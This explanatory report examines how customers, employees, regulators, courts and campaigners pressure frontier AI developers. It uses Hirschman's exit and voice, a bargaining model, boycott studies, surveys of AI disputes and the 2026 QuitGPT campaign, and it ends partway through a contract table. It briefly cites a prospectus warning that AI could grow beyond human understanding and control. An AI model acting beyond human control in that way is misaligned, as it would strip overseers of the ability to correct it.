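# How customers, workers, regulators and the public can influence frontier AI developers

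## Who counts as an outsider, and what do AI developers need from outsiders?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are only a handful: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and xAI, which became part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in 2026. People inside these companies decide what data to train a model on, which tests it must pass before release, what it will refuse to do, who may buy it and where to build the data centres that run it.

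These decisions affect many people besides the companies' customers. An illustrator may find her drawings in the training data, a translator may lose work to the finished model, and a household near a data centre may pay more for electricity. Some possible harms would affect everybody. In the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, in November 2026, Anthropic warned that AI could lead to new bioweapons and could evolve beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control", according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

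An outsider is anyone affected by a developer's decision who has no formal vote on it. Outsiders can still try to change the decision by withdrawing something the developer needs (exit), speaking to the developer while the relationship continues (voice), or taking the matter to a body the developer does not control (contest).

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The terms "exit" and "voice" come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who asked in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) how people respond when a firm, a public service or a state gets worse. They can leave (exit), or stay and try to get it changed (voice). When customers leave, managers see sales fall and learn that something is wrong, but not what. Complaining takes more effort, and managers may ignore it, but they can learn from a complaint what the customer dislikes.

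Hirschman also argued that easy exit can weaken voice. The customers who care most about quality tend to be the first to notice a decline and the first to leave, and they would also have complained the loudest. His example was the Nigerian railways, where dissatisfied shippers switched to lorries, the state covered the railways' losses, and few people with influence remained to demand better service. Loyalty works against this effect because people who are attached to an organisation put off leaving and may use the time to press for improvement, though they may also put up with the decline in silence.

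Hirschman soon revised his view of voice, and the revision applies to AI more closely than the book does. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty: Further Reflections*, an essay first published in 1974, Hirschman (1980) judged that his advocacy of voice had been "too timid". He had treated voice as a burden that people try to avoid, but he now argued that some people find taking part rewarding in itself when the public interest is at stake. He therefore expected a food product to lose customers if its taste got worse, but to draw protests if it endangered health. The same division is plausible for AI models. A subscriber who finds a chatbot's prose dull can solve the problem by cancelling, but one who fears that the model could help someone build a weapon gains no protection that way, because the model remains available to everyone else.

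The essay also discusses products whose makers do not yet know how to make them well. Hirschman's example was day care for small children, where demand had grown faster than anyone's knowledge of how to meet it. Producers in this position need detailed information about their performance, and customers who leave without saying why provide none. A producer may not even notice the loss, because if several suppliers are equally unsatisfactory and customers move back and forth among them, each gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. This is a real possibility for AI because there are so few frontier developers to choose from.

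Leaving can also be difficult. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines the users who campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o against OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o model. Many relied on ChatGPT for work or study. Some also regarded the model as a companion whose identity was tied to that platform, so moving to a rival would have meant losing the companion anyway. Collective protest was the only response they had left. The case fits Hirschman's expectation that people turn to voice when exit is difficult, but these users were unusually attached, so it is weak evidence about ordinary subscribers.

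### Contest

Some people can neither leave nor make themselves heard, which Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* treats as a sign of oppression. The illustrator is in roughly this position. She was never a customer, so she can't take her business elsewhere and the developer has no commercial reason to answer her letters, but she can sue.

Contest means forcing the issue in a forum that the developer does not control, such as a court, a regulatory agency, a legislature or a planning board. Hirschman defined voice so broadly that it includes contest. For him, voice was any attempt to change an objectionable state of affairs rather than escape from it, including an appeal to a higher authority. But this definition groups a lawsuit with a letter to the chief executive, and the difference between them is important. A developer can ignore the letter, but it cannot lawfully ignore an injunction,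 which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it.

To use contest, the illustrator needs a law that gives her a claim, and the money and patience to pursue it. A resident who objects to a data centre needs a board with the power to refuse a permit. Where no such law or board exists, they can still object, but only as a form of voice.

### What a developer needs

How much any of this matters depends on what the developer would lose. Anthropic is the clearest example because it had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) puts revenue at about $16.96 billion for the third quarter and $33.24 billion for the first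 nine months. US securities rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus but accept unaudited figures for part of a year, so the 2026 figures warrant a little more caution than the earlier ones.

The figures for OpenAI are much less reliable because they are unaudited run rates from anonymous sources. A run rate takes a recent period's revenue and scales it up to a full year. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), an anonymous source told Reuters in October 2026 that OpenAI had informed investors of a run rate of $50 billion, with $70 billion projected for the end of the year. Axios had already reported a figure of nearly $70 billion in late September. Unless the two reports count different things, at least one of them is wrong.

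Businesses that pay by use supply most of Anthropic's revenue. The five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. That is roughly $1.7 billion each on average, about what nine million people would pay over the same period at $20 a month. A single large customer can therefore threaten a loss that individual subscribers could match only if millions of them acted together.

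Developers also need investors, because they spend heavily before they earn. According to Mint, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the middle of 2026 and still held about $132 billion of it in cash and short-term investments. Its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion. Reserves this large could let Anthropic tolerate losing customers, as the managers of the Nigerian railways did because somebody else covered their deficit. But Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) puts the company's planned spending on cloud services, computing and infrastructure at $518 billion, and many of the contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Anthropic could easily withstand a short boycott, but a lasting fall in revenue would be harder to withstand.

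Most of that money goes to the companies that supply computing power, which could in principle do a developer more harm than anyone else but have little reason to. Amazon and Google rent computing capacity to Anthropic and are also among its largest shareholders. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC among the investors who put in a further $26 billion privately at the time of the share sale. These suppliers profit when Anthropic grows, and cutting it off would damage their investment.

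Skilled staff are a scarcer input than money. Belfield (2020) surveyed campaigns by AI researchers and engineers in *Activism by the AI Community* and attributed their successes partly to high demand for a limited supply of talent. He quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, as saying "there aren't enough researchers to go around". That was six years ago, and developers may not always depend so heavily on researchers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the company's core business plan as having its AI systems improve their own successors, which would reduce its need for human researchers if it succeeded.

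The table sets out these needs together with the less easily priced ones.

| What a developer needs | Who supplies it | How they can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Subscribers, businesses, governments | Cancel, switch to a rival, refuse to renew a contract |
| Capital | Shareholders, lenders, technology companies | Decline to invest, sell, attach conditions |
| Skilled staff | Researchers, engineers, other employees | Resign, refuse an assignment, turn down an offer |
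| Chips and computing capacity | Chip makers, cloud companies, governments that license exports | Limit supply, sell to others first, refuse a licence |
| Land and electricity | Landowners, local authorities, utilities and their regulators | Refuse to sell, deny a permit, delay a grid connection |
| Data | Publishers, artists, website owners, users | Block automated copying, refuse a licence, opt out, sue |
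| Legal permission | Legislatures, agencies, courts | Pass a restriction, open an investigation, issue an injunction |
| Public standing | Journalists, researchers, campaigners, voters | Publish damaging findings, protest, back hostile candidates |

Public standing is the vaguest of these needs, and it matters mostly through its effect on the others. A developer with a bad reputation finds it harder to hire, win permits and keep legislators' support. The direct effect on sales probably depends on the type of customer. Belfield argued that companies that sell to consumers are more exposed to public sentiment than companies that sell to businesses, which would make Anthropic less exposed than a developer that depends on consumer subscriptions.

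The people with the strongest reasons to object to a developer's conduct seldom have the most to withhold from it. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on AI companies and international law, describes this as the tragedy of AI governance, in which "users have interest but no leverage" while the companies have leverage but no interest in limiting their own profits. Leverage here means the loss that an outsider can impose on a developer or spare it. The claim is fair for a user acting alone but too strong as a general rule. The paper itself partly concedes this when it suggests that organised users might gain some of the bargaining power that organised labour won for workers. The claim also leaves out the leverage that people gain by contesting a developer's actions, for example in court, where a single plaintiff with a good claim can impose a loss far greater than the value of her business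 as a customer.

### Who holds the votes

Very few people have formal control inside the developers. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. Its seven co-founders own about 10% of the shares, but a majority of them, as few as four people, directs a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters, including the election of some directors. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, and Anthropic's strategic partners have minimal voting rights despite investing billions. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic justifies this arrangement on the grounds that reducing the risks of AI requires control and capital in fewer hands. A sceptic would reply that it also shields the founders from anyone who thinks they are handling those risks badly.

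The one counterweight is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose few members are neither employees of Anthropic nor investors in it, and who elect a majority of its board. But thezvi says the founders can overrule the trust if enough employees side with them, and expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left.

A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has ultimate authority at OpenAI. Since a restructuring in October 2025, it has appointed the board of the company that develops and sells the models. At other developers, the founders control the company through their shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, and Musk controls SpaceX and, through it, xAI. As a result, people who aren't investors have no election in which they could outvote those in charge.

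Most employees count as outsiders because they lack decision rights, even if they work in the building, know the unreleased model and can speak to a manager directly. Belfield points out that almost all members of the AI community are employees rather than owners, and that they influence management by bargaining with it. An engineer who thinks a release is unsafe can argue against it or resign, which Hirschman calls voice and exit, but the release may still go ahead.

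Many employees are harder to classify because they own shares, and at Anthropic their votes can help overrule the trust. But voting on corporate matters doesn't give them a vote on whether to release a model. It therefore makes sense to classify people separately for each decision. The head of a safety team who has the authority to block a release is an insider to that decision, but may be an outsider to a decision about military contracts.

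### When pressure counts as influence

Outsiders have influenced a decision if it would have been different without their pressure. It is not enough that they demanded something and then got it. For example, by Belfield's account, 50 signatories pledged in April 2018 to stop all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. The boycott changed KAIST's research only if the university had planned to do such work and then dropped the plan. If it had never planned to, the boycott still obtained a public assurance, which has some value.

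The test also counts partial changes. If pressure leads a developer to release a model three months later than planned, or with an extra safeguard, that is influence over the date or the safeguard. Influence is harder to judge when several pressures arrive together. Suppose a large customer and a regulator both object to a product, and either objection would have been enough to stop it. The product would still have been stopped if only one of them had objected, so testing each objection separately would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. It is better to ask what would have happened without both. The test will also miss some influence, because a developer that expects trouble may drop a plan before anyone outside has heard of it.

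Nobody can observe what the developer would have done without the pressure, so judging whether the pressure changed its decision requires indirect evidence. The best evidence is usually a document that records what the developer intended before the pressure began. Without one, it helps to know whether rivals that faced no such pressure made the same change at about the same time, and whether the developer had a commercial reason to make it anyway. Public explanations are weaker evidence, because a company may prefer to present a forced change as its own idea, and campaigners have an incentive to take credit for a decision the company would have made anyway.

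## When does a threat from outside change a company's decision?

A company that faces a threat has to compare what it stands to lose by refusing with what it must give up by agreeing. A simple bargaining rule expresses the comparison. The company concedes when

(probability that outsiders carry out the threat) × (loss if they do) × (share of that loss that conceding would avert) > (cost of conceding)

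Suppose a group of business customers threatens to leave a developer unless it adds a safeguard to a model. In this invented example, the managers see a 20% chance that the customers will carry out the threat, which would lose the company $500 million in revenue. They think adding the safeguard would save 80% of that revenue, since some customers might leave anyway. Adding it is therefore worth 0.2 × $500 million × 0.8 = $80 million. The developer will add the safeguard if it costs $50 million but refuse if it costs $300 million, as it might if it delayed a launch.

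Managers estimate these probabilities and losses themselves, and they can be wrong. Outsiders can therefore sometimes change a decision just by changing these estimates, for instance by showing managers signed commitments to leave.

A threat is credible when the developer expects outsiders to carry it out if the developer refuses their demand and to drop it if the developer agrees. Both conditions are equally important, though campaigners tend to focus on the first. If customers demand a safeguard but will leave whether or not the developer adds it, their threat gives the developer no financial reason to do so.

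### What weakens a threat

Free-riding often weakens collective threats. Everyone who wants the safeguard will benefit if the developer adds it, whether or not they helped win it, so each customer is tempted to stay and let the others leave. If half of them stay, the loss falls to $250 million and conceding is worth only $40 million, less than the $50 million the safeguard costs. Managers who expect free-riding may also assign a lower probability to the walkout happening at all. A single very large customer has less reason to free-ride because its own departure makes a visible difference.

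A concession averts a smaller share of the loss when the demand is vague. If campaigners ask a developer to "act responsibly", its managers can't tell which change would satisfy them, and supporters may want different things. Suppose the managers expect a concession to save only 40% of the revenue at risk. Conceding is again worth $40 million, even though the threat is as large and as likely as before.

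Some threats are also hard to call off. A campaign such as QuitGPT, which urged people to cancel ChatGPT, can announce that it has won, but it can't make the people who left come back. Similarly, a newspaper can't undo the effect of an investigation that people have already read. A plaintiff can settle a lawsuit and a union can end a strike, so they have something definite to offer in return for a concession. A concession also achieves less once customers have left, because it can prevent only further losses.

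A company may refuse a demand it could cheaply meet because it fears that giving in will invite more demands. If managers expect a $50 million concession to bring another demand of the same size, they will count its cost as $100 million and refuse, even if conceding would avoid $80 million in losses. Competition can also raise the cost of conceding, because a developer that delays a model alone may lose customers to rivals. The same delay would cost it less if a law imposed it on all developers.

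The rule leaves out some motives. Managers will be more willing to concede than the financial costs alone suggest if they privately agree with their critics, and less willing if they resent being pushed. The rule also applies only to decisions the company makes. When a planning board or a court decides the matter, what the company would lose by conceding no longer determines the outcome.

### Research on boycotts

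The economists David Baron and Daniel Diermeier developed a formal model of conflicts between activists and companies in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2007). In their model, a campaign consists of a demand, a reward if the company meets it and a harm if it doesn't. Activists also choose which company to target. Companies know this, so before anyone threatens them, they may change their conduct or build a reputation that leads activists to choose another target. A company may resist a demand it could easily meet to protect that reputation.

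If both sides could foresee the result, there would be few boycotts, because the company would give in at once to any threat worth heeding and activists wouldn't make other threats. In Baron's earlier work, boycotts happen because neither side knows how stubborn the other is. Each learns as the dispute goes on, and if both turn out to be stubborn, the boycott can continue indefinitely.

According to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), Brayden King, who studies social movements at Northwestern University, examined 133 boycotts that began between 1990 and 2005 and were covered by five national US newspapers. They targeted 177 firms, and about a quarter of the boycotts won a concession.

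A company can concede more than a boycott demands. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) describes a boycott of Toyota that Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called in 2001 over an advertisement it considered racially stereotyped. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced a 35% increase in its budget for spending with minority businesses. When a Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring television programmes the group found offensive, the company responded after two months by buying newspaper advertisements that declared its support for "traditional American values on television". It spent money on its image without directly giving the boycotters what they wanted.

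King attributes the success of boycotts more to publicity than to lost sales. The average target's share price fell by 0.5% after a boycott was announced, and by a further 0.7% for each day of national press coverage, even if consumers kept buying. An earlier paper on boycotts from the same period, *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008), found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention. The effect was stronger if the company's reputation had recently declined.

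Companies that ranked highly on *Fortune* magazine's list of admired firms didn't suffer at first when they were boycotted, perhaps because investors trusted them. But boycotts of these companies were unusual enough to be news, and attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of unranked companies and six times as much as boycotts of companies in the middle of the list. King concluded that admired companies do better to concede early.

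Activists had more control over the coverage than over the initial fall in the share price. Formal organisations, public demonstrations and celebrity support all attracted journalists, but King found that none affected the market's reaction, which depended mainly on the target. Large companies were more vulnerable, and companies with spare resources were better protected. An earlier study that King led found a similar result for protests. According to BYU News, it examined 342 protests reported in *The New York Times* and found that share prices fell by a tenth of a percent for every paragraph of coverage, while the number of protesters made no difference.

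Every boycott in the sample had already reached a national newspaper, so the success rate for boycotts in general is probably lower than a quarter. Some of the companies might have made the change anyway. Coverage and concessions may also share a cause, since a serious scandal attracts journalists and gives managers a reason to act even without a boycott. The effect on share prices is also disputed. Koku, Akhigbe and Springer (1997) found that the share prices of boycotted firms rose.

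King later wondered whether the growing number of campaigns was making each one less effective. According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, he suggested that a company might now do better to "wait it out", since a boycott could be in the news one day and gone the next.

### Why AI developers may react differently

Anthropic was worth over $2 trillion on its stock-market debut, so the 0.7% fall in King's figures would erase about $14 billion for each day of coverage. That number doesn't belong in the bargaining rule, because a lower share price reduces shareholders' wealth on paper without taking cash out of the company. It affects managers mainly through their own shares and the price at which they can raise more money. A developer whose shares don't trade publicly has no daily share price, though bad publicity could still weaken its position in the next funding round.

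Investors in these companies are also paying for growth they expect years from now. This makes a temporary loss of subscribers less worrying, especially for a developer with Anthropic's cash reserves, since King found that spare resources protect a company. But a threat to future growth, such as a lasting restriction on what a developer may sell, could be more alarming than it would be to a car maker or a restaurant chain. Expected growth also makes some concessions more expensive. Postponing a new model may mean giving up a large part of the business investors are paying for, whereas Toyota could withdraw an advertisement and go on selling the same cars.

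Interviews with people who work on AI suggest that publicity matters to their employers too. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) reports 2023 interviews with 16 practitioners from 13 companies about what had led their employers to spend more on making AI fair and safe. All 16 mentioned the fear of bad press. Six used other companies' public failures to persuade their own managers. One explained that press attention makes lawsuits more likely, and that even a weak lawsuit could expose embarrassing documents if it reached the stage where the parties must disclose evidence.

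The same fear sometimes made companies less open. One participant's company kept quiet about its work on responsible AI because it expected journalists to criticise whatever it announced. Wang and colleagues also report that nobody raised collective action or activism, although one participant mentioned boycotts and grassroots campaigns that had changed a company's priorities. Most participants worked in other industries, such as finance and entertainment, and they described their employers' motives from memory.

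### Forty-three disputes over AI

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, by Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), is the broadest comparison of disputes over AI. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", which returned 296 results, and added cases from news reports and two earlier academic collections. Removing duplicates left 87 candidates. They kept disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable company or authority and took concrete action, and excluded manifestos, academic criticism and general online discussion. They stopped adding cases at 43, when further ones revealed nothing new about their research questions.

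One researcher wrote a timeline of each dispute and classified who was involved, what they wanted, how the target responded and what happened. Two others each checked half of the cases. They disagreed with the first researcher on 12 cases, mostly because they had found more evidence, and settled the differences by discussion.

Pi and colleagues describe cases involving four kinds of challenger. Affected individuals usually complain or sue after they have suffered a loss. Public-interest groups support them, or act for the public when a harm is spread too thinly for anyone to bring a case alone. Unions, professional bodies and groups of employees often object before any harm has occurred. Regulators normally have authority over companies, but they count as challengers here because gaps in the law, technical secrecy or national borders can leave them making demands they cannot enforce.

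The companies and public bodies responded in six ways:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions |
| Deny or play down the harm | An executive of the US National Eating Disorders Association accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
| Restrict who can complain, or where | Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company based in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it |
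| Defend the system | Boris Johnson, then UK prime minister, called an algorithm for awarding school grades "robust" |
| Withhold information | Idaho claimed that its formula for disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring warehouse workers and continued the practice meanwhile |

Several of these arguments eventually failed. A tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate the customer, and a court rejected Clearview's claim. But the challengers had to spend time and money answering the arguments, so even an argument that failed could help the company that made it.

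Pi and colleagues distinguish four levels of outcome. An individual may get compensation or a corrected decision. The organisation may repair or withdraw the system. A structural outcome changes a law, a policy or the way a whole service operates. The fourth level covers disputes that stay unresolved or bring only a symbolic response. These levels don't have to come in order. Character.AI, which offers conversations with AI characters, decided to stop open-ended chats for under-18s while lawsuits by bereaved and injured families were still going on.

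### Why some disputes succeeded

Five factors recurred in the histories of the 43 cases, and most of them correspond to a term in the bargaining rule.

Challengers did better when the harm was tangible and they could trace it to someone's decision. These conditions presumably make a lawsuit or complaint more likely to succeed. Meeting them was a problem for people who accused Workday, a maker of recruitment software, of discriminating against job applicants. The alleged harm was spread across thousands of applicants and many employers, and Workday said that the employers made the hiring decisions. A court let the case proceed on another legal theory, but it remains unresolved.

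Coalitions and publicity made complaints harder to ignore. In the United States, survivors of faked sexual images worked with campaign groups and helped win the Take It Down Act of 2025, a federal law against such images. But even a large coalition could fail if its target had little reason to give in.

A third influence was how much the target stood to lose by giving in, which depended partly on whether it had an alternative ready. In 2020 an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of grades for A-levels, the exams that decide university places in England. The government abandoned it within days and used teachers' assessments instead. São Paulo's metro had no equally convenient substitute for its facial-recognition system, and the authorities argued that the system was necessary for public safety and too expensive to give up.

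The power to enforce a decision also made a large difference, and it explains why two disputes had different results even though both involved well-documented violations and organised opponents. Data-protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million, but the company has avoided paying most of it because it has no assets in the European Union. Authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books in its training data could use US copyright law in a US court, and they obtained a settlement of at least $1.5 billion.

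The last factor was how challengers framed the problem. In 2012, people with disabilities sued Idaho over the formula that set their care budgets. When the state refused to disclose the formula, they argued that they had been denied a fair chance to challenge cuts to their budgets, a claim they could make without knowing how the formula worked. In 2017 they won a settlement requiring the state to replace it. Officials still hadn't fully complied eight years later, when a court found the responsible department in contempt and appointed someone to supervise it. Framing and evidence were decisive early in the case, but almost everything depended on enforcement after the settlement.

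Pi and colleagues conclude from comparisons like these that plenty of one factor doesn't make up for a lack of another. A bigger coalition can't substitute for an enforceable law, and clear proof of harm may achieve nothing if the company sees no workable alternative.

The bargaining rule explains part of this. Its first three terms multiply, so if one of them is zero, increasing the others has no effect. For example, if nobody has the legal power to collect a fine, making the fine larger doesn't strengthen the threat. But when all the terms are above zero, one can compensate for another, so doubling the loss makes up for halving the probability. The conclusion Pi and colleagues draw is therefore stronger than the rule implies. Their cases can't settle the matter because they describe the factors without measuring how much of each was present.

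### Anticipated harms and demands against the core business

Challengers who asked companies to give up something central to prevent a future harm did especially badly. Pi and colleagues discuss three examples: the opposition to São Paulo's facial recognition, Google employees' protests against Project Nimbus (a cloud contract with the Israeli government), and the 2023 open letter asking developers to pause training more powerful models for six months. All three had organised supporters and plenty of publicity.

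The demands that Google withdraw from the Nimbus contract and that AI companies pause training were hard to win because the threats behind them were easy to discount and the demands were expensive to meet. When a harm hasn't happened yet, there is usually no victim with a claim for damages, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it will happen at all. This makes a response that would hurt the company less likely and easier for managers to discount. The Nimbus contract's terms also prevented Google from withdrawing under pressure, and a pause in training would have interrupted the main commercial activity of the companies that received the letter calling for it.

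These three cases combine both disadvantages, so we can't tell from them which one was responsible. Other cases in the collection suggest that pressure can succeed even when the harm is only anticipated. Apple announced in 2021 that it would scan users' photos for child sexual abuse material, paused the plan a month later after objections about privacy, and eventually cancelled it. In 2019, San Francisco voted 8 to 1 to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition, after a coalition of 26 organisations argued for acting before the technology spread. Google let Project Maven, a military contract for analysing drone footage, expire after employees protested. None of these decisions required an organisation to give up its main business.

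When harms are expected but have not yet happened, Pi and colleagues recommend that challengers collect evidence and win procedural safeguards before demanding complete withdrawal. This is sensible advice for opposing a surveillance system whose errors will accumulate in public records. It is less satisfactory for people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI, because the most convincing evidence would be the catastrophe itself. They would have to rely on evidence that can appear earlier, such as test results and smaller incidents.

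The study is a limited guide to frontier developers. Only four of its cases directly concern how these developers build their models: the authors' lawsuit against Anthropic, a lawsuit over OpenAI's use of personal data, a hunger strike outside Anthropic and the pause letter. Only the authors' lawsuit had produced a substantial change. Many of the other disputes concern governments, police forces or companies that used someone else's software, which may respond to pressure for different reasons. For instance, a government has to answer to voters, and a charity can switch off a chatbot without losing its main source of income.

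Pi and colleagues also relied on public sources and chose cases for their variety, so the proportion that succeeded cannot be used to estimate a general success rate. Companies that quietly changed their plans after a private complaint would not appear in those sources, which probably makes companies look more resistant than they are. The researchers already knew how most disputes had ended when they identified the factors that mattered, and hindsight can make an outcome look more predictable than it was. Some classifications are also doubtful. For example, their table records compensation and institutional reform in a dispute over wages at McDonald's, but their summary of the same dispute describes the proceedings as ongoing.

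### Why organisations abandon AI systems

Outside pressure looks less important in a study of abandoned systems rather than public disputes. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) asked why organisations decide not to build an AI system, or stop building or using one. They sorted possible reasons from academic papers, journalism and industry reports into six categories, then applied the categories to 91 abandoned systems from a public collection of AI incidents and to cases that 28 practitioners reported in an anonymous survey.

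The survey yielded 12 systems that organisations had actually abandoned. The table compares the reasons for abandoning them with those for the publicly reported systems. A system can count under several reasons, and the table gives a range where the paper has two figures for the same category.

| Reason | 91 publicly reported systems | 12 systems in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
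| Feedback or resistance from people affected or involved | 45–48 | 6 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37–38 | 1 |
| Problems with data, design or performance | 23–26 | 11 |
| Shortage of money, skills, time or computing power | 4 | 6 |
| Changing priorities and other organisational problems | 3–10 | 8 |

Much of the contrast comes from how the researchers collected their cases. Systems enter the incident collection because somebody has criticised them, and organisations abandoned 85% of these after putting them into use. The surveyed practitioners mostly described projects that ended earlier, when few people outside the organisation would have known about them. One organisation gave up trying to build its own large language model to compete with commercial ones, partly because it didn't have enough data and computing power.

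Twelve projects are far too few for reliable percentages, and the respondents, whom Chappidi and Singh found through professional networks, may not be typical. The feedback category includes clients and experts whom an organisation chose to consult, as well as protesters. Even so, the survey is a useful check on collections of public disputes. It suggests that many systems disappear because they don't work well enough or cost too much, without anyone threatening the organisation.

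Outsiders may still influence such decisions by changing the costs. Chappidi and Singh suggest that organisations might take privacy risks more seriously if they counted the expense of lawsuits and investigations when deciding whether to build a system. In terms of the bargaining rule, a company loses little by abandoning a project that is already late and over budget, so a modest legal risk could be enough to end the project. The same risk would have less effect on a finished product with paying customers.

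Financial explanations can conceal other reasons. When Stanford University took down Alpaca, a language model that critics had faulted for producing misinformation, a spokesperson cited the cost of running it. Cost may have been the deciding factor, or just an easier reason to give in public.

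## Can consumers change a developer's conduct by leaving?

The clearest test so far is QuitGPT, the 2026 campaign to get people to stop using OpenAI's ChatGPT. On 27 February OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the US Department of Defense, and thousands of angry users removed the app. Three days later the company announced stricter limits on surveillance. The order of events suggests that the users brought about this change, though other people were also pressing OpenAI at the time.

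### From political donations to the Pentagon

QuitGPT began in early February, before there was an agreement to protest against. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, many organisers were reacting to donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections) that supports Donald Trump. Others objected that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) screened job applicants with a tool that ran on an OpenAI model. Brockman told *Wired* that he had donated to support the AI industry.

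On Friday 27 February, the Pentagon said it would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the military's classified networks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly supported Anthropic's position earlier that week. Common Dreams quotes two people who said they were cancelling their subscriptions and another who accused Altman of undercutting Anthropic.

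OpenAI published part of its Pentagon contract on Saturday and argued that it contained more safeguards than Anthropic's. That night, Altman admitted while answering questions on X that the deal "was definitely rushed" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). Anthropic's chatbot Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store the same day.

On Monday 2 March, Altman told employees in an internal message that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and set out new contract language. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the two sides had agreed on the wording but not yet formally signed it. Demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on Tuesday 3 March, too late to have caused the amendment, although QuitGPT had advertised the protest in advance.

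### How many people left?

QuitGPT claimed that 1.5 million people had "taken action" by the time of the amendment, and 2.5 million within days. A footnote on its website defined taking action as sharing the campaign on social media or joining it on the site. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) describes the larger figure as a mix of cancellations, pledges and shared posts. The figures could therefore include people who shared a post but kept paying for ChatGPT.

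MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reported that 1.5 million of the 2.5 million had cancelled paid subscriptions. This looks like a mistake, because a few days earlier 1.5 million was the campaign's total for all kinds of action.

Most of those 1.5 million had also joined before the Pentagon agreement. *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the campaign's count as 700,000. A comment below it, posted by 27 February, updates the count to 1.2 million.

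The app-data company Sensor Tower provides figures that don't come from the campaign. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US uninstalls rose 295% on 28 February, to almost four times the previous day's number. The average daily change over the previous 30 days had been 9%. A steadier comparison, between the four days from 28 February to 3 March and the 30 days before them, shows that uninstalls roughly tripled.

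Lee gives no absolute numbers, so we can't tell how many people removed the app. If 20,000 Americans normally removed it each day, tripling that for four days would mean 160,000 extra removals, or 800,000 if the normal number was 100,000. Removing the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a browser.

Sensor Tower estimated that active use changed much less. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but they were only 2% below the previous week, so most of the fall was probably the usual weekend dip. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on Monday.

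Claude ranked 124th in the US App Store on 28 January, and on 2 March it passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time. But the ranking reflects new downloads, and ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large. People who download Claude may keep ChatGPT too. Claude's downloads had also jumped by 37% on the Friday, when the main news was Anthropic's refusal, so some of the new users were probably rewarding Anthropic rather than punishing OpenAI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes the surge as a sign that Anthropic's principles may suit its market better than critics had assumed, but a few days of downloads are weak evidence for that.

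Lee's data end on 3 March, too early to show whether the people who left came back. The campaign continued, and by June it claimed four million participants. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the campaign based this figure on "website signatures, share counts on social media, and credible app usage data", and that ChatGPT remained enormously popular. By the autumn, anonymous sources put OpenAI's annual revenue run rate at $50 billion or more, compared with just over $20 billion for 2025. Revenue can grow while a company loses customers to a boycott, particularly if businesses supply the growth. But the boycott did not "push OpenAI over the edge", as its organisers had hoped.

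### What the amendment changed

The table compares the contract language OpenAI first published with the additions it announced on 2 March, both from OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| Subject | Original language | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "All lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and safety protocols | None |
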